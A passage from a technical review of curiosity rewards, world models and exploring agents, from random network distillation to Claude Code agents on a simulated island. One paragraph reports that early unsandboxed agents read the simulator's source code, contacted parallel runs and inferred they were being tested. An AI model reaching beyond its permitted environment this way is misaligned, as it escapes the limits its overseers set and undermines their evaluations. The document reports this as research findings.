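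Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure familiarity in another way. They pass every image through two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns the image into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers. The reward is the second network's error:

intrinsic reward = ‖second network's output − first network's output‖²

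The second network reproduces these meaningless numbers well only for images like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, training the network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons a prediction can be wrong: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, or a failure of training. Only the first is a good reason to explore. In random network distillation, the correct answer is a fixed function of the image, and the network trained to predict it can compute that function. This rules out errors from randomness or an inadequate model.

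The two-colour screen therefore stops producing reward once both colours are familiar. The outcome is less clear for real static, because every frame is new. The reward fades only as the second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for static in general, so the method may still reward the television's novelty, though it doesn't reward its unpredictability.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Without any reward from the game, their agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks: the random network needs suitable starting weights, and the reward disappears over time as the second network adapts. If the second network generalises well enough, even places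 the agent has never visited may earn it little reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the reward more consistent by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution.

### Information gain and empowerment

Information gain rewards a result by how much it changes the agent's beliefs:

information gain = KL(beliefs after the result ‖ beliefs before it)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs stay the same and grows as the new beliefs differ more from the old. Suppose the robot counts white and black screens and starts by treating every proportion of white screens as equally likely. A first white screen raises its prediction of white from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. After 100 looks, half of them white, another white screen raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.505, a gain about 1,200 times smaller. The robot would therefore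 soon lose interest in the television.

A large neural network has no simple table of beliefs to compare, so designers estimate the gain. One method trains several models on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. With the television, all the models learn to predict white half the time, so they agree and the agent stops being rewarded for watching. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) reports that a related reward, the variance of prediction errors, can help agents explore random surroundings.

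Empowerment is a reward for control. The formula for a state s is

empowerment = max I(A; S′), with the maximum over all ways of choosing actions in s

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, which measures how much can be learned about the action by observing the next state. In a hallway with four doors to four different rooms, the robot has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. On ice, where every action sends it sliding in a random direction, it has none. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes empowered agents as ones that "keep their options open".

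A television without a remote control gives the robot no empowerment, because nothing the robot does affects the picture. But a remote with 100 working channel buttons would give it 6.6 bits of empowerment, more than three times as much as the hallway. Unlike surprise, this reward doesn't fade with familiarity, so the robot could keep pressing buttons forever.

### What each reward did in a world of ice and lava

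Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared novelty, information gain and empowerment as rewards in a small grid world. They also tested the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. Lava squares killed the agent, and ice squares made it slip at random. The agent started in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava.

Their first agent kept a table of squares and directions and learned the outcomes of each action by counting them. Over 10,000 steps, it discovered the most states when driven by information gain, but it often died. Random outcomes take many more visits to learn than predictable ones, so the agent kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. With empowerment alone, it never left its starting state and never died. The sum of the two gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths, because the agent explored most of the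 world but avoided places it couldn't control once it had recognised them.

The second agent was Dreamer, which learns its own description of the world from images. With empowerment as its reward, it explored the starting room but never got through the gap. Novelty now worked badly for a different reason. The researchers defined novelty as −log of a state's share of visits, but here the states were Dreamer's internal descriptions, which kept changing as it learned. The agent could therefore earn the novelty reward without going anywhere new. Of the three rewards, novelty produced the least varied observations and actions.

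Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random, and tested it on task rewards in new layouts. Novelty and information gain did best in the predictable worlds, while empowerment did better in the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as each single reward, though their advantage was smaller than for the first agent.

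In the harmless random world, information gain led the agent to watch walls that moved at random, and it seldom reached the goal squares. The researchers note that in theory this shouldn't happen. The formula they used for Dreamer, which compares the agent's estimate of the current state after seeing an image with its prediction just before, probably explains much of it. Each time the agent looks at the two-colour screen, it goes from 50 per cent to certainty and receives a reward of one bit, even if it has long known the odds. The formula therefore measures surprise, so the television keeps attracting the agent, as it does when the reward is prediction error.

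In the predictable worlds, empowerment kept the agent in what the researchers call a "comfort zone", the open areas away from walls where it had the most ways to go. In the random worlds it kept moving, because standing still no longer preserved its options. These are small grid worlds, and the first agent's results come from five runs per reward, but the data each reward produced clearly depended on the agent's surroundings as well as on the reward's formula.

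### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Crafter is a simplified game in the style of Minecraft, in which players gather food, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (*PNAS*, 2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play it for up to 20 minutes. None had seen the game before. The researchers showed them how the controller worked but gave them no goal or score. The children took over 1,300 actions on average and the adults over 2,700.

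For comparison, the researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 runs per kind. APT received a reward for visiting varied states, and NovelD received one for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, which it detected by random network distillation. The third kind received a task reward for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. A fourth group acted at random.

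Lidayan and colleagues scored players on the number, breadth and depth of their achievements and on how much of the map they covered. Adults beat both kinds of curious agent on every score. NovelD did about as well as the children except on map coverage, where the children beat every agent. The study's preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reports that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions to reach a similar level. However, people brought years of experience to the game while the agents started from nothing, so better motives can't explain the whole gap.

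The researchers also calculated three quantities from everyone's play. Entropy measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different states:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time in state s. For information gain they used log(1 + N), where N is how often the player has tried an action in a state. The first try adds 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10, whether or not the player learned anything. Empowerment followed the usual formula, with probabilities that they estimated from the player's own experience and a total over all states.

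Entropy and empowerment rose with achievement scores in both adults and children. Information gain also rose with scores in adults, but the link was weaker in children. The preprint had found no significant link between information gain and scores in either group. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing, and that children may know less about which actions are likely to work.

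These correlations are weaker evidence about motives than they may appear. A state in this analysis includes the player's inventory, so making a pickaxe also puts the player in new states, which tends to raise entropy and adds to the empowerment total. People who play well may therefore end up with high empowerment whether or not they seek it. NovelD achieved more empowerment than the children without being rewarded for it. The researchers didn't train an agent on empowerment because calculating it at that scale would have taken too much computation.

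In all groups, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early on and control a better one later. Some children talked to themselves while playing, and among the ten who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements (correlation 0.80). Ten children is a very small sample, and children who are more eager to explore may also talk more about goals.

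### Adding curiosity to a task

Most agents with an intrinsic reward also have a task, and the usual method is to add the two rewards together:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β determines how much of the task the agent will give up for curiosity. Suppose the cup robot can spend its evening either fetching four cups or taking 100 looks at the two-colour screen, and its intrinsic reward is prediction error. The screen yields about 33β in an evening, so the robot abandons the cups if β exceeds about 0.12. The bell yields at most β/3 over the robot's whole life, so β would have to exceed 12 before the robot would miss a single trip for it. Whether a given β disrupts the robot's work therefore depends on what is in the house.

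If the intrinsic reward fades, the total reward eventually approaches the task reward. Until then, the values the agent is learning keep changing. An old estimate of a room's value still includes the novelty reward the room offered at the time, so the agent may return for a reward that is no longer there.

Burda and colleagues also found that curiosity rewards and task rewards may need to be added up over different periods. An agent in a video game normally stops counting rewards at "game over". If this also applies to curiosity rewards, an agent that dies trying a risky jump to a secret room could lose everything it might have discovered later, so it becomes too cautious. They therefore let the total for curiosity rewards continue into the next game. If they did the same with the game's score, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly.

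They therefore keep two value estimates, one for each kind of reward, and use the sum to train the policy:

V = V(task) + V(intrinsic)

Each estimate can have its own discount factor and its own rule for when to stop counting reward. Counting curiosity reward past "game over" increased the number of rooms the agent found but made little difference to its score. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. When both totals stopped at "game over", two estimates worked no better than one. *When should agents explore?* (2021) uses the same division in an agent that learns action values, with a second set of estimates for the intrinsic reward alone.

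Some designs separate the policies as well. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) built a Dreamer agent with one policy for exploring and another for the task. The exploring policy gathers the data and trains only on intrinsic rewards. The task policy trains only on predicted task rewards, in sequences generated by the shared world model. While the agent explores, task rewards affect neither the world model nor the exploring policy.

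With separate policies, the designers don't have to find a β at which the robot will still fetch cups. They can let one policy seek surprise for its own sake, then switch to another that was never rewarded for surprise. But the exploring policy may still watch television, and the task policy would then have to learn about the kitchen from a world model trained mostly on static.

The exploring policy also trains on imagined sequences, with intrinsic rewards calculated for each step. The agent can therefore learn to seek out places where it expects novelty before visiting them. This partly addresses the weakness of bonuses that an agent can receive only after a visit, but the agent still relies on its world model to imagine the unfamiliar place.

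### Whether curiosity is neutral between goals

An intrinsic reward doesn't refer to any task, so it removes the bias that comes from exploring only where the current task has produced rewards. If the owner decides that the robot should collect plates instead of cups, a reward for visiting places it has rarely been stays the same, and the robot still goes to the cellar. However, the knowledge it gains this way doesn't necessarily serve all goals equally.

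But the robot's time is limited, and each intrinsic reward leads it to spend more of that time on some experiences and less on others. The table lists the preferences that follow from the formulas.

| Intrinsic reward | Experience it favours | Experience it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Rarely visited states, however dull | Practice that takes many repetitions in one place |
| Prediction error | Anything the model predicts badly, including noise | Familiar events, however important |
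| Random network distillation | Images unlike earlier ones | Important changes that are hard to see |
| Information gain | Results likely to change beliefs, including dangerous ones | Rare exceptions to rules the agent already trusts |
| Learning progress | Skills that are improving quickly | Skills with a slow start |
| Empowerment | Places with many reliable options | Dead ends, narrow passages and random events |

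These preferences affect which tasks the agent can do later. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards in the same Dreamer framework and found that none was best across all environments, kinds of observation and ways of training the world model. When the agent controlled a simulated body and observed its joints, many of the rewards led to task policies as good as those of an agent trained directly on the task. In a fast version of Crafter, the best reward led to only 51 per cent of the directly trained agent's performance. Many rewards for variety or control improved on random exploration in the simulated bodies but not in Crafter. Rewards based on surprise and uncertainty did best overall.

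What an agent prefers to explore depends partly on how it represents its surroundings, even when its reward formula appears neutral. APT was rewarded for reaching varied states, yet the states it visited had the lowest entropy of the three kinds of trained agent that Lidayan and colleagues analysed. They measured variety in features such as the player's inventory and the object in front of the player, while APT estimated it from its entire input. They suspect that APT explored meaningless variation, much like an agent in front of a noisy television.

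An agent's goal determines which variation is meaningless to it. Pathak and colleagues designed their features to ignore moving leaves because the leaves make no difference to an agent that has to cross a game level. An agent that will later have to estimate the wind would need data on how the leaves move.

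## How the experience gathered limits the world model

An agent's values can shape its world model through the data, because they determine where the agent goes, and through the training target, because designers often train the model to predict the agent's own rewards and value estimates. Suppose an agent has to estimate the wind but has no useful model of moving leaves. It may never have gone outdoors, so its data contain no leaves and it needs new experience. Or it may have watched leaves for hours while its designers trained its model to predict only what affects its score, in which case it could learn about leaves from recordings it already has.

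### Predicting the world and predicting a routine

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish between a model of what would follow from any actions and a model of only the interactions that actually occur. In their example, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, which we can picture as a coin in a closed box. The agent can toss the coin again or leave it alone. After either action, a sensor reports heads or tails, and we can suppose it is right nine times in ten.

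If the agent tosses the coin and reads heads, the probability that the coin shows heads is 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If it then leaves the coin and reads heads again, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. A third heads makes them 729 to 1, or 0.9986. When the probability of heads is p and the agent leaves the coin, the next reading is heads with probability

0.1 + 0.8p

This gives 0.820, 0.890 and 0.899 for the three cases. A model that covers all possible actions must distinguish these cases because they lead to different predictions. The agent could keep leaving the coin forever, so the model needs infinitely many states.

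Now give the agent a fixed routine. It tosses the coin and then leaves it once. If the reading after that is heads, it leaves the coin once more. Then it starts again with a toss. Five states are now enough to predict everything that happens:

| What has happened | Probability of heads | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The routine has just ended | Makes no difference | Toss |
| Toss, with reading heads | 0.9 | Leave |
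| Toss, with reading tails | 0.1 | Leave |
| Toss and leave, with readings heads, heads | 0.988 | Leave |
| Toss and leave, with readings tails, heads | 0.5 | Leave |

Baltieri and colleagues add a sixth state to cover every action outside the agent's routine, and the model makes no prediction there. These actions include a third "leave" and a second toss immediately after the first. The second toss would come out fifty-fifty, which is the simplest fact about the box, but the agent never tosses twice in a row, so its experience doesn't include this case.

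A model of the environment that covers only the agent's actual behaviour provably never needs more than one state beyond those needed to predict the agent and environment together. So a compact model that predicts an agent's experience very well is weak evidence that the agent's surroundings are simple or that the agent understands them, because the model may be accurate only because the agent follows a routine.

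### Planning where the data run out

A neural network normally has no sixth state and will produce a number for any action. Suppose the agent has tossed the coin, left it twice and read heads each time. In its data, the next action after this history is always a toss, so the next reading is heads half the time. A network can ignore the action, predict 0.5 after this history, and fit the data as well as any model could. If a planner uses the network to predict the reading after leaving the coin a third time, it still gets 0.5, although the right answer is 0.899. A few random actions would help, but more data from the same routine won't, because the history always determines the action and the network can't separate their effects.

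Planning makes such errors worse because it favours the options that the model overrates most. Say the cup robot can make a familiar trip that yields 4 cups or any of ten unfamiliar trips that would each yield 3. Its model is right about the familiar trip, but for each of the others it predicts 5 cups or 1 cup at random. The planner chooses an unfamiliar trip if at least one of the ten predictions is 5, which happens 99.9 per cent of the time. With only one unfamiliar trip to consider, it would make this mistake half the time, so a more thorough search does more harm here.

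If the robot makes the trip, it finds 3 cups and can correct its model. It doesn't make the trip when the model predicts only 1 cup, so those underestimates stay uncorrected, just as low value estimates do. An agent that trains entirely inside its model, as Dreamer 4 did, can't correct even the overestimates until it acts in the real environment.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to limit the damage from model errors. PETS plans with a set of models whose predictions include uncertainty, MBPO keeps imagined sequences short, and MOPO and COMBO use conservative training objectives for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. A simple conservative rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With a penalty of 2 cups on unfamiliar trips, a prediction of 5 cups becomes 3, and the robot sensibly makes the familiar trip. But if an unfamiliar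 trip leads to the cellar, where there are really ten cups, the same penalty keeps the robot away. Caution protects the agent from its model's errors, but it also keeps the agent from gathering the experience that would correct them. A curious agent would instead add a bonus for uncertainty.

### Models that predict only what matters for reward

A world model usually learns to predict the next state or observation as accurately as possible, whatever the agent is going to use it for. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with a limited network should use it for predictions that matter to its planning. They start from the Bellman update, the calculation by which a planner revises its value estimate for a state s:

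new value of s = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

Here v is the current value function, which gives a value for every state. The average is over the actions that a policy takes in s and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same update in every state for every policy and value function in the set.

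For example, a kitchen radio might be equally likely to be playing music or news when the cup robot comes in. There are four cups either way, so both states are worth 4. A model that always predicts music gives the correct average next value, 4, and is simpler than an accurate model. Then the owner asks the robot to record the news, which makes the state with news worth 10 and the state with music worth 0. The true average is now 5, but the model gives 0. The robot may have heard the news hundreds of times, but its training never required the model to represent it.

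Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions to the set never lets more models qualify, and usually rules some out. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 400 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Each pairing of a policy with a value function adds ten equations, one per state, so a single pairing leaves most of the model undetermined. Four sufficiently different policies, each paired with ten sufficiently different value functions, give 400 equations, and only the true probabilities satisfy them all. A very inaccurate model can be enough for an agent with one narrow aim, but an agent with many different aims needs a more accurate one.

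Trying to predict everything can also make a model less useful for choosing actions. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a network can't represent the world perfectly, the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even if the network could have represented one that is. For example, a small network might be able to track either a moving picture made of 100 dots or one cup on the table below it, but not both. Tracking the picture fits the data better, but only the cup brings reward. In 2020, the roboticist Nathan Lambert and colleagues used the term "objective mismatch" for the problem of training a model to predict accurately and then using it to choose actions. In their experiments, more accurate next-step predictions did not always lead to better control.

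### How MuZero's model fares with unfamiliar policies

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero turns the current situation into a list of numbers and predicts how that list would change with each possible action. Its training doesn't require the numbers to describe the board or the screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model learns to predict three things at each step: the reward, the actions that MuZero's search would favour, and the value estimate. Only the reward comes entirely from the environment. The other two depend on the agent's search, and therefore on what it currently values.

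Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. They compared the rewards that each model predicted for short sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error. This held in all three environments and at every stage of training, and seemed to become clearer as training went on. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead.

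The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and smaller in Breakout, where the predictions covered five steps instead of ten. Such errors matter for planning because a longer search through a model won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy will earn more.

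A policy network normally guides MuZero's search by suggesting promising actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the environment's true rules.

MuZero performs well all the same, and part of the reason is how the policy network directs the search. In each simulation, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

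Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average outcome the model has predicted for a so far, π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives to a, N is the number of simulations so far, N(a) is how many of them tried a, and c is nearly constant. Suppose two actions look equally good, and the policy network gives one 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. The search won't try the unlikely one until it has run about 100 simulations. This keeps the planning close to what the agent already does, where its model is most accurate. He and colleagues confirmed in Cart Pole that the simulated sequences contained smaller errors with this guidance than without it.

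A model can support much more ambitious planning if it evaluates policies the agent has never followed. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops Grimm and colleagues' idea into a condition on the long-run values of policies. According to the paper, the weakest version of this condition that guarantees optimal planning covers every deterministic policy, or every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. MuZero collects data from only a tiny fraction of these policies.

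These experiments don't show how much of the error comes from the narrow data and how much from the training target, since MuZero's values shape both. They also used a basic version of MuZero in three fairly simple environments. He and colleagues suspect that models trained to reconstruct their observations, like Dreamer's, may generalise better from small amounts of data.

### Changing who gathers the data

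Researchers can isolate the effect of the data by changing only how the agent collects them. An early example is Plan2Explore (2020), reviewed in Latyshev and Panov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its separate exploration policy looks for places where several models make different predictions. After exploring without any task, it could learn tasks inside its world model and often did nearly as well as an agent that had received task rewards from the start. The ExORL project (2022) similarly let curious agents collect data before adding task rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods learned well from these datasets, even without the conservative objectives that designers usually add for fixed data. But Keller and colleagues' agent, which has the same basic design as Plan2Explore, did much worse with data gathered out of curiosity in Crafter than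 in simulated bodies.

Even good coverage may not be enough if the learner doesn't choose its own actions. In 2021 Georg Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same experience of video games, in the same order, but let only one network in each pair choose the actions. The passive network usually played much worse. When the active network overrated an action, it would take that action and learn from the result. The passive network could overrate an action that the active one had no reason to try, so the error could go uncorrected. These networks learned value estimates, not world models, but a planner that uses a passively trained model faces the same difficulty.

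For language models, data from the agent's own behaviour can be better than random data. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters became better at one way of playing but lost others. The share of puzzles it solved in one attempt rose from 16.3 to 25.6 per cent, while the share it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3 to 34.0 per cent.

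Their method, SPA, adds a stage before reinforcement learning. The model plays the game and, at each turn, describes the current state, predicts the next one and chooses its moves. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states, then train the model on the corrected text. They also add the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text. The table shows the results on Sokoban after reinforcement learning.

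| Training before reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| None, but with coordinates in the text | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Five passes over the model's own play | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Five passes over random play | 20.2% | 50.0% |

The true states seem essential. The extra stage brought no improvement when Chen and colleagues left out the descriptions and predictions. When they instead kept the model's own versions, which were often mistaken, the model later solved only 39.2 per cent of puzzles in one attempt.

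The result for random play is harder to interpret because it measures how well the agent played after reinforcement learning, not how accurately it predicted the game. The training text also included the moves and the reasoning before them, which for random play was always the same sentence about pushing the box to the target. The random data therefore taught the model to move at random and repeat one explanation, and reinforcement learning had to undo this. Each figure also comes from a single run. The experiment shows that random play is a poor starting point when the same weights hold the agent's policy and its world model, but not that random moves teach less about the rules of Sokoban.

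We should still expect random data to be worse here, because random moves rarely push a box anywhere useful. Chen and colleagues found that agents trained with SPA visited fewer states in total than ordinary agents, but many more of the states that matter for success. What they learned was also narrow. After training on Sokoban, the model solved 15.9 per cent of puzzles in another grid game, FrozenLake, compared with 17.2 per cent for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues describe what the agent learns as closely tied to the policy that collected the data, which makes it more like the five-state model of the coin than the infinite one.

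### Why a competent agent must have an accurate model

The strongest theoretical evidence that capable agents can't have badly limited models comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that accepts goals such as "reach the cellar, then return to the kitchen". A goal's depth n is the number of steps of this kind, each of which may take many actions. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, over all goals up to depth n. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then it is possible to work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

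√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of one half is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. For any δ less than 1, the error can be as small as we like if the agent can handle deep enough goals.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose the cellar door sticks and we want to know how often the robot can open it. We ask the robot to press one of two buttons and then try the door 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot will press the right button when k is small and the left one when k is large. If it switches at k = 70, the door must open about 70 per cent of the time. The robot's policy contains this information even if the robot has no separate world model.

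The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the rules don't change, and that the agent can observe the whole state. The agent must also have at least two actions and choose between them without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose randomly and can't observe the whole state. For agents that choose randomly, δ has to be less than one half, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker. The paper also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer of the deep goals than the theorem originally required.

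Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it has to achieve in the next step even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. An agent can also meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that a rare event can happen. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, so the estimate could be off by almost five times the true probability.

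The theorem fits the limits on coverage because it assumes the agent is competent. The cup robot doesn't meet that condition while it knows nothing about the cellar, because it would fail at some of the many goals that involve the cellar. An agent that does meet the condition must have learned about the cellar somehow, whether by going there, by generalising from similar rooms or from somebody else's data. The result also agrees with Grimm and colleagues' findings on value equivalence, in that the model only has to be close to accurate if the range of goals is wide enough.

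Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from random actions, and with more data they could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate, but on average they were. Random data were good enough because a random walk can quickly cover a world this small, but not a large one.

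An agent may also fail to use an accurate model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans with the world model its policy contains. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Most did slightly worse on average when they had this option, though the GPT-5 models did not. Some hardly ever used the copy, and others misread or ignored its results. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may plan better. Better coverage would not have helped the models in this test, because their simulator was already perfect.

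### Letting the world model choose what to try

A world model can also determine which data the agent collects next. *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for systems that improve themselves, is designed to work this way. The policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts their results, and the system carries out the most promising one. The result can then be used to retrain the policy, the world model or both. Cui and colleagues point out that updating either one can harm the other. A new policy proposes actions that the old model has never seen, while a new model changes how the same proposals are ranked. The system therefore tests a new policy and a new model separately and then together, and returns to the previous pair if they fail the joint test.

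One experiment measured the world model's contribution to code repair. A fixed language model proposed four corrections to a faulty program, and the system ran the tests on only one of them, for up to three rounds. Over 200 tasks with three runs each, the system repaired 26.0 per cent of the programs when it picked a correction at random and 26.3 per cent when it used a checker of similar size that doesn't learn from the results. It repaired 29.2 per cent when it used a world model to choose, and 31.2 per cent when the world model also kept learning from the test results. The number of test runs was almost the same in all four cases. The size of the gain from 26.3 to 29.2 per cent is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to 5.5 points.

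The evidence that policy and model improve each other is weaker. In code repair, the policy never changed. In laboratory-planning tests, scores rose from 21.8 to 46.0 per cent over five versions of the policy, but the comparison didn't track changes in the world model. Cui and colleagues updated both on a task of ticking boxes on a web page, where success rose from 51 to 99 per cent. However, a comparison system reached 98 per cent, and PyTorchKR's *RSI-Anything* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the paper and its code, reports that the 99 per cent came from a rule that followed the policy's ranking, not the world model's. Cui and colleagues write that establishing lasting mutual improvement will take joint tests over many rounds.

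Their design also shows how a learning trap could survive in such a system. The system runs only one of four corrections, so the world model gets no feedback on the other three. If the model wrongly gives a certain kind of correction a low rating, the system will rarely run it. The system retrains the model only when it finds the predictions unreliable, not when it has too little data to judge them, so a kind of correction that it never runs wouldn't trigger retraining. The framework lets designers add a rule that deliberately tries uncertain options, but in the code-repair tests the system ranked corrections by their predicted results.

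## Language-model agents that choose their own experience

In Cui and colleagues' code-repair tests, the language model stayed fixed while a separate world model learned. Many language-model agents have no separate world model, and no part of them is trained after release, so what they learn from exploring can affect their later choices only through the notes they write to themselves.

### The loop on fixed weights

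Let θ stand for the model's weights. The agent does two things over and over:

next action = output of θ for (instructions, notes, recent observations)

new notes = output of θ for (instructions, old notes, recent observations)

Since θ never changes, the agent can carry what it learns into the next session only through its notes. Its preferences come partly from dispositions that training left in θ and partly from its instructions and notes.

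One weakness of notes as a world model is that they change only when the agent rewrites them, whereas each new result shifts a value estimate a little. A note such as "there is nothing in the cellar" may also rest on one trial or a hundred, and its wording doesn't show which.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a small simulated island. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire. The agent receives the position and shape of every object as text, and it can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. Nobody tells it that the rock creates new cubes if it lands hard enough.

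Thirteen copies of the agent each spent thirty hours there with no task and no score. A file that they could read but not change described them as naturally curious and easily bored. Each session started with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and the conversation. They kept only the agent's folder, which contained a log of events and a file for knowledge and techniques. At the start of each new session, the agent received the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each event.

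The researchers used resets because, in longer sessions, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Their thirty hours of activity therefore depended partly on the setup. In early runs without a sandbox, the agents also explored places they were not supposed to. Some read the simulator's source code or found and interacted with parallel runs. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing about what it was testing. The researchers then blocked access to everything except the island.

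The agents built towers, drew patterns with the cubes, bowled the rock at pins and ran experiments. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Several discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher because it inherits the speed of the jump. Agent 9 tested this explanation by correctly predicting that a block thrown on the way down would rise less than one thrown from the ground. The researchers hadn't known that throws could work this way, because the coding model that wrote the simulator had added the rule on its own.

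All thirteen agents had the same weights, instructions and island, so their histories must have begun to diverge through chance, mainly the randomness in the text they generated. The notes then carried these differences into later sessions. For example, Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session it would read the list of figures it had already made, think of one that was missing, and make it.

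### What the experience was worth

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four tasks, with one hour and a fresh island for each task. They gave the same tasks to thirteen agents whose memory files contained only the original templates.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 built more than two; the most was 6 |
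| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | About the same; all reached more than 4 blocks |

The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, so a third requires the trick with the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 agents to 2, in either direction, would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The other gains are in the same direction.

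Experience brought no general gain on the tallest-tower task. The researchers suggest that an agent may be able to learn what this task requires within the hour. But experience seems to have harmed the two agents that stopped at 4 blocks, and the researchers suspect that the agents' own notes were the cause.

They tested this by erasing every mention of one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' notes, then comparing each edited agent with the original over five one-hour runs of each task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 averaged two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

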